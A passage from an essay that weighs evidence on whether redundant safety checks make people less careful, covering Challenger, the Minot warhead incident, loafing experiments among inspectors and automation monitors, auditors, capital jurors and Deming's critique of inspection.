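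The second explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who called it the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers repeatedly repaired the problem with the rings, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. By the night of the launch, engineers who feared the cold lacked the data that NASA's procedures required. Sagan accepts that people followed the rules, but says that Vaughan does not explain why. They could have asked for more time, protested harder or pressed for a delay until the afternoon, when forecasters expected warmer weather. He thinks they did none of these things because they trusted the second ring.

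### What the Rogers Commission found

NASA had reasons to distrust the secondary ring long before the launch. The Presidential Commission describes a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted from its analysis that it would close. This movement, known as joint rotation, could pull the metal away from the secondary ring. In a January 1979 memorandum, Marshall engineers called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

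In November 1980 NASA nevertheless rated the joint 1R, its category for parts that have a backup but could destroy the shuttle if both fail. But according to the text below the rating, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would reseal if the primary failed after pressure reached about 40% of its expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall removed the "R" on 17 December 1982. For the three years before the accident, therefore, NASA's official position was that the joint had no dependable backup.

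This supports Sagan in one respect, because it shows that the managers trusted the second ring more than their own organisation's conclusions supported. Thiokol and Marshall also kept printing 1R on most of their problem reports, and one tracking system still listed the joint that way more than five weeks after the accident. The Presidential Commission thought this might have led some managers to believe in a backup that did not exist. The 40% limit also did not rule out Thiokol's argument that night that the secondary ring would seal very early, before the joint opened too far.

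But at least one of the four Thiokol managers had received a direct warning. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, about damage to a related joint in the rocket's nozzle. Boisjoly (1985) explained in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* that the primary ring had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the secondary ring. He added that the same thing could happen in a joint like the one that later failed, and that the outcome would be a "jump ball". Lund had reason to question the backup ring, though the memorandum did not prove that it would fail in the cold.

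NASA did not become stricter about damaged seals when it withdrew the rating, although one would expect it to have done so if trust in the backup explained its tolerance. During the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one problem with the rings in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half the missions had gas leakage or erosion there. NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan's theory predicts this kind of gradual drift. Sagan's theory can explain it too, but only if the managers did not know about the new rating or did not believe it.

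Sagan also dismisses production pressure too quickly. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also described relentless pressure from an accelerating flight schedule. People under pressure can follow every procedure and still choose the interpretation that lets them launch. Overcompensation requires something like this pressure, since a motive to take more risk is one of Hedlund's four conditions.

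Sagan's best evidence is that the managers reversed their position after someone mentioned the secondary ring. This makes it plausible that the ring affected their decision, but they may also have wanted to satisfy NASA and welcomed a respectable reason to do so. Their later recollections cannot separate these possibilities, and no one can observe what they would have done if the joint had had only one ring.

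The second ring may have been harmful in itself. Thiokol lengthened part of the joint to make room for it, and the Presidential Commission found that the longer part bent more easily under pressure than the same part on the Titan, an earlier and very reliable rocket with one ring in each joint. The backup ring thus helped to create the movement that could disable it, which is a common-mode failure. This would have been dangerous even if the second ring had not made anyone feel safer.

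Challenger also provides little evidence about human review. An O-ring is a component, and the nearest thing to a later human check was NASA's safety organisation, whose staff nobody invited to the teleconference. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Presidential Commission was surprised that, after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Engineers seem to have forgotten these colleagues, so it's hard to argue that relying on them made the engineers less careful.

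### Child-resistant medicine caps

Sagan also says research has shown that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles increased child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

The idea goes back to the economist Kip Viscusi, who in 1984 called it the lulling effect. Viscusi found that the 1972 American aspirin rule had not significantly reduced aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend, while poisonings from other painkillers had risen. He attributed about 3,500 additional poisonings a year to the rule. His claim differs from Sagan's because the increase he found was mainly in products the rule did not cover.

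Viscusi thought parents had become less careful with medicines in general. Some also left the caps off because they were difficult to open, which is a different cause from a false sense of safety. *With safety and security, more can be less* adds a similar problem to Sagan's three: people defeat a safeguard when it gets in their way. A cap that was easier to open would help with this problem but could not correct a false sense of safety.

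Later studies of deaths were much more favourable. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reported in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had reduced deaths from prescription medicines among children under five by about 45% compared with the expected rate, saving about 460 lives between 1974 and 1992. In 2002 he estimated that the packaging had cut child deaths from aspirin by about a third.

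Rodgers worked for the agency responsible for the rules, and he had to estimate how many children would have died without them, as Peltzman did for drivers. He also counted deaths, while Viscusi's main result concerned poisonings, most of which children survive. So parents may well have taken less care, but Rodgers's figures make it unlikely that the caps caused more deaths than they prevented. Sagan presents Viscusi's result as established, although it was disputed when he wrote.

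### Replies to Sagan

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, agreed with Sagan that guards are not like spare machine parts. But in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that there was no public data on how strong Sagan's effects were. He mainly criticized Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, everyone's effectiveness is zero.

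Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps by 0.95. The table gives the whole force's effectiveness under each assumption, if guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough to stop an attack.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
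| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Every column assumes that people shirk, but the result is disastrous only in the first. With a multiplier of 0.85, a force eventually becomes less effective as it grows, but slowly. Bunn also doubted that organisations around the world would employ large guard forces if each guard became useless after the first few recruits.

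More guards might make each guard more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose. They might fight if there were enough of them to win. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. But Bunn adds that expanding a force in a hurry can lead to tired guards, weaker background checks and less training.

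Bunn proposed collecting evidence from mock attacks, in which guards and attackers use harmless weapons like those in laser tag. But the guards would know they were being tested, so they would probably shirk less than usual. The tests might therefore be better at showing whether a force can win a fight than whether it stays alert on an ordinary night. Bunn did not discuss overcompensation, so his reply does not address Sagan's argument about Challenger.

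Another reply, John Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), distinguishes the reasoning of a system's designers from that of its operators. Carroll uses the case of two American fighter pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Each pilot was supposed to identify the helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. If the first pilot was careless because he expected a second look, that was upstream relaxation. The second pilot's mistake was to trust an earlier check. Both can occur in the same accident, and adding a third pilot might have made either one worse.

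### The simulation

Data on attacks against nuclear sites are scarce, so Navid Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas with a computer model in 2007. The model, described in *How a System Backfires*, starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Officials notice the shortage after a delay and hire more. With none of Sagan's mechanisms switched on, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

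He then introduced each mechanism in turn. To represent common-mode failure, he assumed that a larger force is harder to supervise and therefore easier for terrorists to infiltrate. Security at first improved, then fell before it reached the desired level. Officials responded by hiring more guards, which allowed more infiltration. To represent shirking, he cut each guard's effectiveness to 70% when the force was 20% larger than normal, and to 55% when it was at least twice as large. Officials had to hire many more guards, which didn't by itself make the sites less secure but did worsen infiltration by increasing the number of recruits.

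The overcompensation hypothesis failed in the model. When officials feel secure, they open additional risky facilities and use existing ones more heavily, so they need more guards. When security falls, they hire guards and cut back the risky work. These responses balance, so security fluctuates around an acceptable level. Overcompensation even reduced the effect of infiltration, because officials scaled back their activity once they saw the danger.

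Ghaffarzadegan says the results support two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode failure and shirking, though only common-mode failure reduced security on its own. He still considers overcompensation a risk. In longer runs, officials kept expanding until the sites were close to the limit of what the guards could protect, and infiltration could then push them past it. The terrorists' initial power affected only how long this took.

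Overcompensation does not appear in the model largely because its officials behave like Wilde's drivers and always learn the true level of security after a delay of some months. The Thiokol managers had no such chance to correct themselves, because the seal's weakness in extreme cold became certain only when the shuttle was lost. A model in which officials can remain wrong about a backup until it fails would better test Sagan's theory.

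The model also measures security by the number of guards relative to the number of sites. If officials open two more sites and double the guards, measured security stays the same, although terrorists have twice as many places to attack. As with the benefits office that took on more claims, the total danger can grow even if each site is no less protected. Sagan's concern about increased production includes this total danger.

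### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

Nuclear weapons custody is a closer comparison to human review because several people must check the same weapons in turn. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles of a type the Air Force was retiring. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones, and nobody at Minot knew they had left.

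The missiles hung in groups of six from frames called pylons. Planners had swapped one pylon for another in the set due to fly, but the storage crew used an outdated paper schedule that did not show the change. The following checks should have exposed the mistake.

| Who | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Inspect the missiles and confirm which warheads they carried | Began inspecting but did not identify the live warheads |
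| Towing crew | Confirm that the missiles had passed inspection | Arrived early and towed them away without confirming |
| Munitions control centre | Verify the status of the pylon | Approved the move without doing so |
| Radar navigator | Inspect the missiles on both wings | Inspected the six on the right wing, all unarmed, and signed for 12 |
| Pilot | Make a final check before departure | Did not make it |

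The crew that attached the missiles to the bomber did not notice the warheads either, and the aircraft stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Barksdale, where it stood for about nine more hours before a munitions crew came to unload it. One member of that crew noticed that some of the missiles looked different. By then the warheads had been out of proper custody for about 36 hours.

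Reliance on later checks is a poor general explanation for the failures at Minot, because only people near the start of the chain, especially the storage crew, had several checks after them. The pilot was the last person to check before take-off, so he had little reason to count on a later inspection. If he or the navigator trusted anyone, it was probably the crews who had already handled the missiles.

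The Air Force investigation, published in October 2007, blamed declining adherence to the rules for handling weapons and found that an informal process had displaced the official system for tracking the missiles. In February 2008 a Defense Science Board task force under Larry Welch, a retired general, described the failures as part of a longer decline in attention to nuclear work across the armed forces. These findings point to poor discipline and weak leadership, but they do not establish that anyone skipped a check because they expected someone else to make another one later.

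Crews may also have expected to find no errors, because earlier flights had carried the same type of missile without incident. One wrong schedule could then mislead people at several stages, much as the cold affected both O-rings. Minot is stronger evidence for common-mode failure than for shirking or overcompensation, because many of the people making the nominally separate checks began with the same false belief.

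An argument for overcompensation would have to rest on decisions made before that day. Minot stored armed and unarmed missiles in the same building, which made a mix-up easier, and the Welch task force criticised the practice. It would be overcompensation in Sagan's sense if commanders had accepted this because they trusted five later checks to catch any mistake, but the inquiries did not show that this was their reason.

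## Experiments on inspectors, auditors and jurors who know that others check too

For small tasks, experimenters can measure the effect of expecting a later check by giving the same work to people who expect one and people who don't, and counting the errors. Accident reports don't allow this comparison, because they cannot show what the Thiokol managers or the crews at Minot would have done without a backup. Psychologists have run many experiments on people who share a task, but in most of them the participant works beside a partner or after one, and only a few study the person who goes first.

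*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) traces this research to Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together pulled less hard than they could alone. The loss was 7% in pairs, 15% in threes and 51% in groups of eight. Some of this loss could have come from people pulling at slightly different moments. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues removed this factor by having people pull alone while believing they had partners. People still pulled less hard with one or two imaginary partners, but adding more made no further difference.

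Social loafing also occurs in mental work. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an everyday object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

In these experiments everyone works at the same time, but the clerk in the benefits office finishes with a claim before the second reviewer opens it. She can see what he did with the claim, while he may never learn what she did. There is no reason to expect the two to respond in the same way, and the experiments suggest that they don't.

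### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams proposed the Collective Effort Model in 1993 to explain why people sometimes loaf in groups and sometimes work harder. The model assumes that people put in effort when they expect it to improve their performance, when better performance leads to some result, and when they value that result.

When someone works alone, his performance leads fairly directly to the result. In a group, his performance has to improve the group's performance, the group's performance has to produce a better outcome for the group, and that outcome has to bring him something he cares about. If any of these links is weak, he has less reason to try.

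When a second reviewer catches most of the clerk's mistakes, the office's results depend less on the clerk's own work. The earlier expression for his loss from uncorrected errors, (1 − *d*)*H*, reflects this. If managers praise or blame the office as a whole, the office's results also have little effect on his own rewards. Judging his work separately would give him a reason to be careful that does not depend on the final decision.

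The model also allows for social compensation, in which people work harder in a group than they would alone. Williams and Karau found in 1991 that this is likely when people care about the group's result and expect their partner to do badly. The expression above cannot explain it. If the second reviewer is useless, *d* is zero and the clerk's errors matter as much as they did before she came, so he has no reason to be more careful. Bertović lists some possible motives for the extra effort. People may want to protect a weak partner from criticism or prove their own ability. They may also see little to lose, since they can take credit for a good result and blame the partner for a bad one.

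Someone who goes second can look at the partner's work and judge how much help it needs, while the person who goes first has only a general belief about who will come next.

### Inspectors who go first

Bertović ran the most direct test of upstream relaxation among these experiments. She studied non-destructive testing, in which inspectors look for defects in a part without damaging it. Her participants examined ultrasonic images of a copper canister component designed for disposing of spent nuclear fuel. They searched for patches that differed in colour from the background, decided which were strong enough to report, and measured their size.

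Each participant did the task twice. Bertović's written instructions told him one time that he was working alone, and the other time that a partner, with whom he could not communicate, would do the task after him. The partner did not exist. Bertović balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either. She told all participants that the study was comparing the efficiency of individuals and teams, counting both accuracy and time.

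Thirty-two people took part, and the 29 who finished were all men, with an average age of 26. Twenty-three were trainees in non-destructive testing and six were researchers. The 20 images contained 37 patches that they should have reported. Bertović calculated the share of patches they found and the share of found patches they measured correctly, excluding three very faint patches from the second score.

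She had predicted that people would do worse when they expected a partner to follow, but neither measure differed significantly between the two conditions. In both, participants missed one patch on average and raised no false alarms. They measured about five patches wrongly when working alone and about six when expecting a partner.

Bertović suggests several reasons. The trainees may have valued the task as a chance to learn, and the subject of nuclear waste may have made it feel important. They took part in groups of up to ten, often with classmates or colleagues, and may have assumed that the partner was one of them. People in close groups tend to work hard for one another. She also acknowledges weaknesses in the design. Participants may have realised they were doing the same task twice, the instruction may have made little difference to their motivation in such a short session, and the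 task may have been too simple.

The result does not rule out a modest effect. A comparison of 29 people has about a three in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but less than a one in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. If the extra measurement error were real, errors would have risen by about 20%. That rise would offset only 5% of the expected benefit of a second inspector who catches 80% of errors, but almost half the benefit of one who catches 30%.

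Bertović also kept the results anonymous in both conditions. Participants faced no personal consequences for errors their partner caught, so they had little reason to fear the later check, which should have encouraged them to relax. But participants working alone faced no personal consequences for their errors either. Many experiments find loafing because people working alone expect someone to judge their results. Without that difference, the two conditions may have felt much alike.

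An earlier experiment gives some support to the opposite view. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people doing a routine error-checking task. According to Bertović, the participants were students looking for 12 errors in a transcript. Some worked alone, and others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or a faculty member and a student together would also check the material before or after them. Those working alone made fewer errors than those who believed there was another checker. Participants made more errors when they thought the other checker was reliable, and loafed less when the experimenters could identify their work.

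This is a reason to be cautious about Bertović's null result, but does not directly contradict it. Her summary of the experiment combines people who expected a later check with people who knew of an earlier one, and either group could have produced most of the difference. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a chain of checks can strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on its status.

### Checkers who go second

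In her other experiment, Bertović gave 55 people a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector and asked them to check it. She had planted 13 errors: three missing patches, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. She told some that the inspector had long experience and told the others nothing about him. She expected the first group to trust the report more, but what they were told made no significant difference. Both groups rated their own performance above the inspector's.

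The checkers' results had fewer missed patches and false alarms than the report they received, which Bertović interprets as social compensation for a poor partner. The result is weak evidence of extra effort, because a checker who starts from a report with 13 errors can improve on it by doing an ordinary job. Bertović had no comparison group of people checking alone, and points out that none was possible because checking someone's work always involves another person. The many errors also undermined the test of trust, because participants could see that the experienced inspector was careless.

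The second checker appears to relax when the first is good. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after a partner whose results they could see. Those who found that their partner made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a similar experiment with a robot. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards with defects already marked, supposedly by a robot arm called Panda but actually by the experimenters. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

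Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed more than twice as many. The two groups spent the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. The researchers suspect that people working after the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

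The evidence for this difference is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had registered their prediction beforehand, which makes a one-sided test defensible, but the result rests on only five defects per person. Onnasch and Panayotidis found no difference in performance in an earlier experiment in which people packed coloured cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot.

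The same pattern can appear when people work with software instead of a robot. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (2023), Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues ran experiments with 239 people who made criminal justice decisions with advice from an AI system. The researchers tried to induce loafing by showing participants a series of correct decisions by the system. These participants did badly when the system then made a mistake.

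One way to stop second checkers from relying on the first is to hide the first checker's result from them, which is called a blinded check. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, with 198 people who worked in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This comparison does not show whether either kind of pair took less care than people working alone.

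The clerk in the benefits office also checks second, after an automated system has drafted the decision. If the system is usually right, he may look at its drafts without really taking them in, as the students seem to have done with the robot's boards. An organisation that adds a second reviewer and then finds the clerk inattentive could easily attribute this to the new reviewer, when he had formed the habit while checking the system's work.

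### Partners who watch at the same time

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have found loafing most consistently when two people watch the same automated system at once. This arrangement resembles the one Sagan describes for nuclear guards, and the loss of effort is close to what he calls social shirking.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, used a computer simulation of a control room in a chemical plant. The participants, 35 students and one other person, had several jobs to do at once, including monitoring an automatic system's diagnoses of conditions in reaction chambers and checking them against the raw data. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings within a short time. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, all correct, though the experimenters had said that it might make mistakes.

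In half the design, each participant was solely responsible for this job. In the other half, each participant shared it with someone at the next desk, and the experimenters said they would evaluate only the pair's joint performance. If either partner checked a diagnosis, the check counted for both.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
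| Both members of a pair together | 125 |
| A pair in which each member works as if alone (calculated) | 137 |

Each member of a pair did about 25% fewer checks than someone working alone. The last row shows what two people would have achieved if they had each checked at the solo rate and chosen independently which diagnoses to check. The second person would then have added about 25 checked diagnoses but actually added about 13, so roughly half the expected gain was offset. The gain of 13 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

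People with one partner made about 0.75 times as many checks as people working alone. This is a larger drop than the factors of 0.85 or 0.95 that Bunn guessed for guards, but the pair still did at least as well as one person. The experiment measured clicks in a simulated chemical plant, which is very different from guarding a nuclear site, so the result may not apply to guards.

The gap developed during the session, as people working alone did slightly more checks over time and people with partners did slightly fewer. As in the circuit-board experiment, the difference did not show up in participants' own reports. The two groups reported similar motivation and felt similarly responsible for the outcome.

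*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments on whether feedback helps when two people monitor the same automatic system. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two of them together did no better than one person. In other pairs, expecting feedback on individual performance after the experiment was enough to make people work about as hard as those working alone, and these pairs found more failures than a single person.

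Earlier experiments in Berlin fit this pattern. In 2013 Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel found that people with a partner monitored an automatic system less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, but that individual feedback reduced this effect. Marold's experiments in 2011 tested how people's beliefs about their partner affected their checking. People checked less with a partner than alone, even after hearing that the partner was well motivated. When they heard that the partner might be loafing, they put in more effort, as the theory of social compensation predicts.

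Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment with a less clear result. She assigned 48 students to work alone and 96 to work in pairs in a simple flight simulation. An automatic aid told them when to respond to instruments, but it did not announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the instruments were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than students working alone.

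Loafing could explain why having a second crew member did not help, but so could the multiplication problems that the co-pilot had to solve while watching the instruments. Skitka did not measure how closely each person watched. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed. Teaching them about the specific errors that people make with automatic aids reduced that number to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

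The benefits office could adopt individual feedback as a remedy, but the clerk's position differs from that of someone in a pair. In the Berlin experiments, each person could hope that the partner was checking the same diagnosis at that moment, and neither left a record for anyone to examine later. The clerk leaves a signed decision that shows the second reviewer what he did. Conditions that encourage loafing between equals may be missing when one person reviews the other.

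### Auditors and others who expect a review

In accounting firms, junior auditors have long recorded their tests and conclusions in working papers, which more senior colleagues review before the firm signs its opinion on a company's accounts. Researchers have therefore been able to test professionals who are used to having their work checked.

Johnson and Kaplan (1991) asked auditors to judge the risk that a company's inventory had become obsolete. Those who expected to have to justify their judgements agreed more closely with one another and better understood how they had weighed the evidence. Closer agreement doesn't show that their judgements were more accurate, but there was no sign that expecting a review had made them careless.

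The form of the review also affects how auditors work. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) compared auditors who expected a reviewer to discuss their work face to face with auditors who expected an electronic review. The face-to-face group felt more accountable, made better judgements and relied less on the previous year's working papers, but worked less efficiently. This fits the earlier point about *z*, the penalty for being caught, since a mistake is more embarrassing when the reviewer discusses it in person.

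More effort does not always lead to better work. Tan and Kao (1999) found that accountability improved auditors' performance on harder tasks only if they had the necessary knowledge and, for the most complex task, good problem-solving ability. It made no difference on a simple task. Accountability can also encourage people to please the reviewer. Wilks (2002) found that auditors who learned a partner's opinion before evaluating the evidence interpreted it in ways that suited that opinion. If the second reviewer in the benefits office is known to be strict about one kind of claim, the clerk may take more care to satisfy that reviewer without making more accurate decisions.

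These experiments support the accountability effect, but their conditions differ somewhat from those in the benefits office. The auditors expected someone to question them about their judgements, but they had no reviewer who would quietly correct every mistake before the work reached the client. The experiments therefore tested the part of review that encourages care more thoroughly than the part that might discourage it.

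Research on automation has found a similar result among students and a weaker one among professionals. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used accountability as a remedy for people's overreliance on automatic aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in an experiment that students made fewer errors from this overreliance when accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

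In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this does not show that adding a review would have made the others careful. The experimenters' instructions may have made little difference because the pilots already felt responsible.

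### Jurors and *Caldwell v. Mississippi*

Unlike auditors and pilots, jurors have no career or professional reputation to protect, and a reversal on appeal has almost no consequences for them. Their *z* is therefore close to zero, which is when a later check should reduce care the most.

The US Supreme Court considered this danger in 1985 in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*. A jury had convicted Bobby Caldwell of murdering a shopkeeper during a robbery and had to decide whether he should be executed. His lawyers asked the jurors to think about their responsibility for his life. The prosecutor replied that their decision was not final, because it was "automatically reviewable" by the Mississippi Supreme Court. The jury sentenced Caldwell to death.

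The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence, holding that a death sentence cannot stand if the state has led the jurors to believe that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. The Court was concerned that jurors would expect more from an appeal than it could provide, because appeal courts normally defer to a jury's choice of sentence and cannot see the defendant and witnesses as the jury did. In terms of the earlier calculation, the jurors would relax because their estimate of *d* was much too high.

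The Court also described how later review could bias jurors as well as make them careless. Jurors who are unsure may want to leave the decision to somebody else, but if only death sentences are reviewed, they can do so only by choosing death. Their errors would then tend toward death sentences. Similarly, a benefits clerk might refuse every doubtful claim if a second reviewer checked only refusals, leaving the decision to her.

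The Court was reasoning about how jurors would probably behave and did not need to prove that the prosecutor's words had changed the verdict. The Capital Jury Project later interviewed more than a thousand people who had served on American death penalty juries and asked who was responsible for the punishment. Most placed the main responsibility on the defendant or the law, and few placed it on the jury or themselves. This shows that jurors can distance themselves from a sentence, but not that they do so because of appeals, since a juror who says the law required a death sentence may feel that way whether or not another court will review it.

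A comparison between states addresses the question more directly. In some states the jury only recommended a sentence, and a judge made the final decision. Bowers, Foglia and colleagues (2006) used the project's interviews to compare jurors in these states with jurors whose decision was binding. They found that jurors who only made a recommendation were less inclined to accept responsibility and more inclined to rush. But the states differ in other ways, and a judge who decides afresh takes over much more of the responsibility than an appeal court that checks for errors. The interviews also relied on what jurors remembered and were willing to say about a life-or-death decision.

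The German trial judges mentioned earlier put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, but jurors may not behave the same way. A judge may care about being overturned, which is less likely to motivate jurors because they will probably never hear of it. We can't estimate from the interviews or *Caldwell* how many more wrong decisions jurors make when they expect an appeal.

### How far the results for people who go first can be trusted

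Bertović's experiment was short, most of her participants were trainees, and they knew they were taking part in a study. Each of these conditions could hide a drop in vigilance that would appear at work.

Participants who spend less than two hours on an unfamiliar task have no time to learn that someone else will correct their mistakes. Bertović's inspectors never saw their imaginary partner catch anything. A clerk may need months without complaints before he trusts the second reviewer, and by then his standards may have slipped without his noticing. In the Berlin experiments, loafing increased over time, even within 48 minutes.

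Trainees and students may find a task more interesting than people who have done it for years, because it is new to them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes a member of the circuit-board experiment's team, who expects much greater losses of motivation in longer shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Experience could also help sustain motivation, since professional inspectors know what a missed defect can do.

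Inspectors work differently when they are observed. Bertović describes a study by Gaal and colleagues in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have inspected much faster. They said they feared that their superiors would evaluate them. Once the researchers assured them that the results were anonymous, they worked more as they did in practice. An experiment can therefore make everyone so careful that a later check has no visible effect. Bertović avoided some of this by keeping her results anonymous, but her participants still knew that a researcher would examine the results.

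These weaknesses cannot fully explain Bertović's null result, because the Berlin experiments shared most of them. Those experiments also used students, took place in a laboratory and lasted little more than an hour at most. They still repeatedly found that people made fewer checks when a partner was watching the same system. If people who go first relaxed as readily, a similar experiment should have had a fair chance of showing it. Bertović's design was less sensitive in one respect, however, because each person worked under both conditions and may have carried habits from one to the other.

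The experiments give little evidence that people who check first become much less careful right away when they know others will check after them. The audit studies suggest that they become more careful when a reviewer will question them personally. The jury interviews suggest that the first decision-makers may relax when they have nothing to lose from being corrected, but the interviews do not measure how this affects errors. None of these studies followed experienced workers for months while a second reviewer corrected their mistakes without telling them, which is when workers have the most reason to relax.

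## Factory inspection and Deming's objection to it

Factory workers may spend years making parts that an inspector then checks, so they have far longer to start relying on the inspector than participants in any laboratory experiment. The best-known attack on this arrangement came from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers from 1950 and later set out fourteen points for management. In the third, which begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he told companies to build quality into the product instead.

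In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish translation of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) gives three arguments against factory inspection: it comes too late, inspectors are unreliable, and dividing responsibility among several people leaves nobody responsible. The first two would hold even if workers were as careful as ever. Only the third implies that people take less care because someone else will check.

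### Late and unreliable inspection

A part's quality is already set by the time an inspector sees it. Rejecting or repairing the part doesn't change the machine or material that caused the fault, so the next batch will be no better. Deming therefore thought that routinely inspecting everything amounted to planning to make defects. Rejected parts may not even be repaired, but instead pile up until production runs short and someone uses them as they are.

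Deming gives the example of a state office that issued car ownership documents. The supervisor believed that only one error in seven came back for correction, and that correcting those cost the state a million dollars a year. She had found a $10,000 computer program that would point out inconsistencies as the typist filled in the form. Deming would have started with clearer forms and better training, and bought the program only after the typists could do without it. This order would also have made the typists less likely to become dependent on the program, though he does not give this as his reason.

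His second argument concerns *d*, the share of errors that a checker catches. Deming says inspectors can miss up to 40% of errors, and he gives figures on how much they disagree. At one plant, four inspectors received randomly assigned finished pieces from the same 17 workers. Two inspectors rejected 13.0% and 15.4% of their pieces, and the other two rejected 4.4% and 5.6%. The plant had never clearly defined what counted as a defect.

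At another plant, an inspector examined 225 items a day for two months and reported an average of 8.8% defective, with suspiciously little variation. Chance alone should have taken the daily figure to 10% or more on about a quarter of days. Deming and a colleague learned of a rumour that the manager would close the plant if the defect rate ever reached 10%, and concluded that the inspector was protecting 300 jobs. The problem disappeared when the manager left. Cases like this also make upstream relaxation hard to measure, because a plant's defect records partly reflect how its inspectors behave.

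Good supervision can make inspectors more consistent. Deming's paper *Some theory of the influence of the inspector and environmental conditions* describes a survey of buried gas pipes at 640 points. Four inspectors independently examined some of the same holes, and their supervisor could stop the work and retrain them if their results diverged. The analysis found no important differences between the inspectors. Unreliability is therefore a reason to manage inspection better as well as to do less of it.

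### Five signatures and eleven proofreaders

Deming supports the argument about divided responsibility with two stories. In the first, the rules required five inspectors to sign for a critical part. One inspector explained that he examined the part if he was the first to sign. Otherwise he assumed the first person had examined it, and just signed. This is misplaced trust in an earlier check, like the second fighter pilot's over Iraq. The first inspector is the only one who examines the part, even though four more checks are supposed to follow his.

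The second story came from Deming's friend David Chambers. A printing company had every proof read 11 times, yet its work was full of errors and customers complained. According to Deming, each reader was relying on the other ten. If so, the first reader was relying on people who came later, which is upstream relaxation. But the anecdote is second-hand, and it doesn't include a count of the errors each reader found or a comparison with fewer readings. All 11 may have missed the same errors because they were hard to see, or the company may have added readers because its typesetting was so bad.

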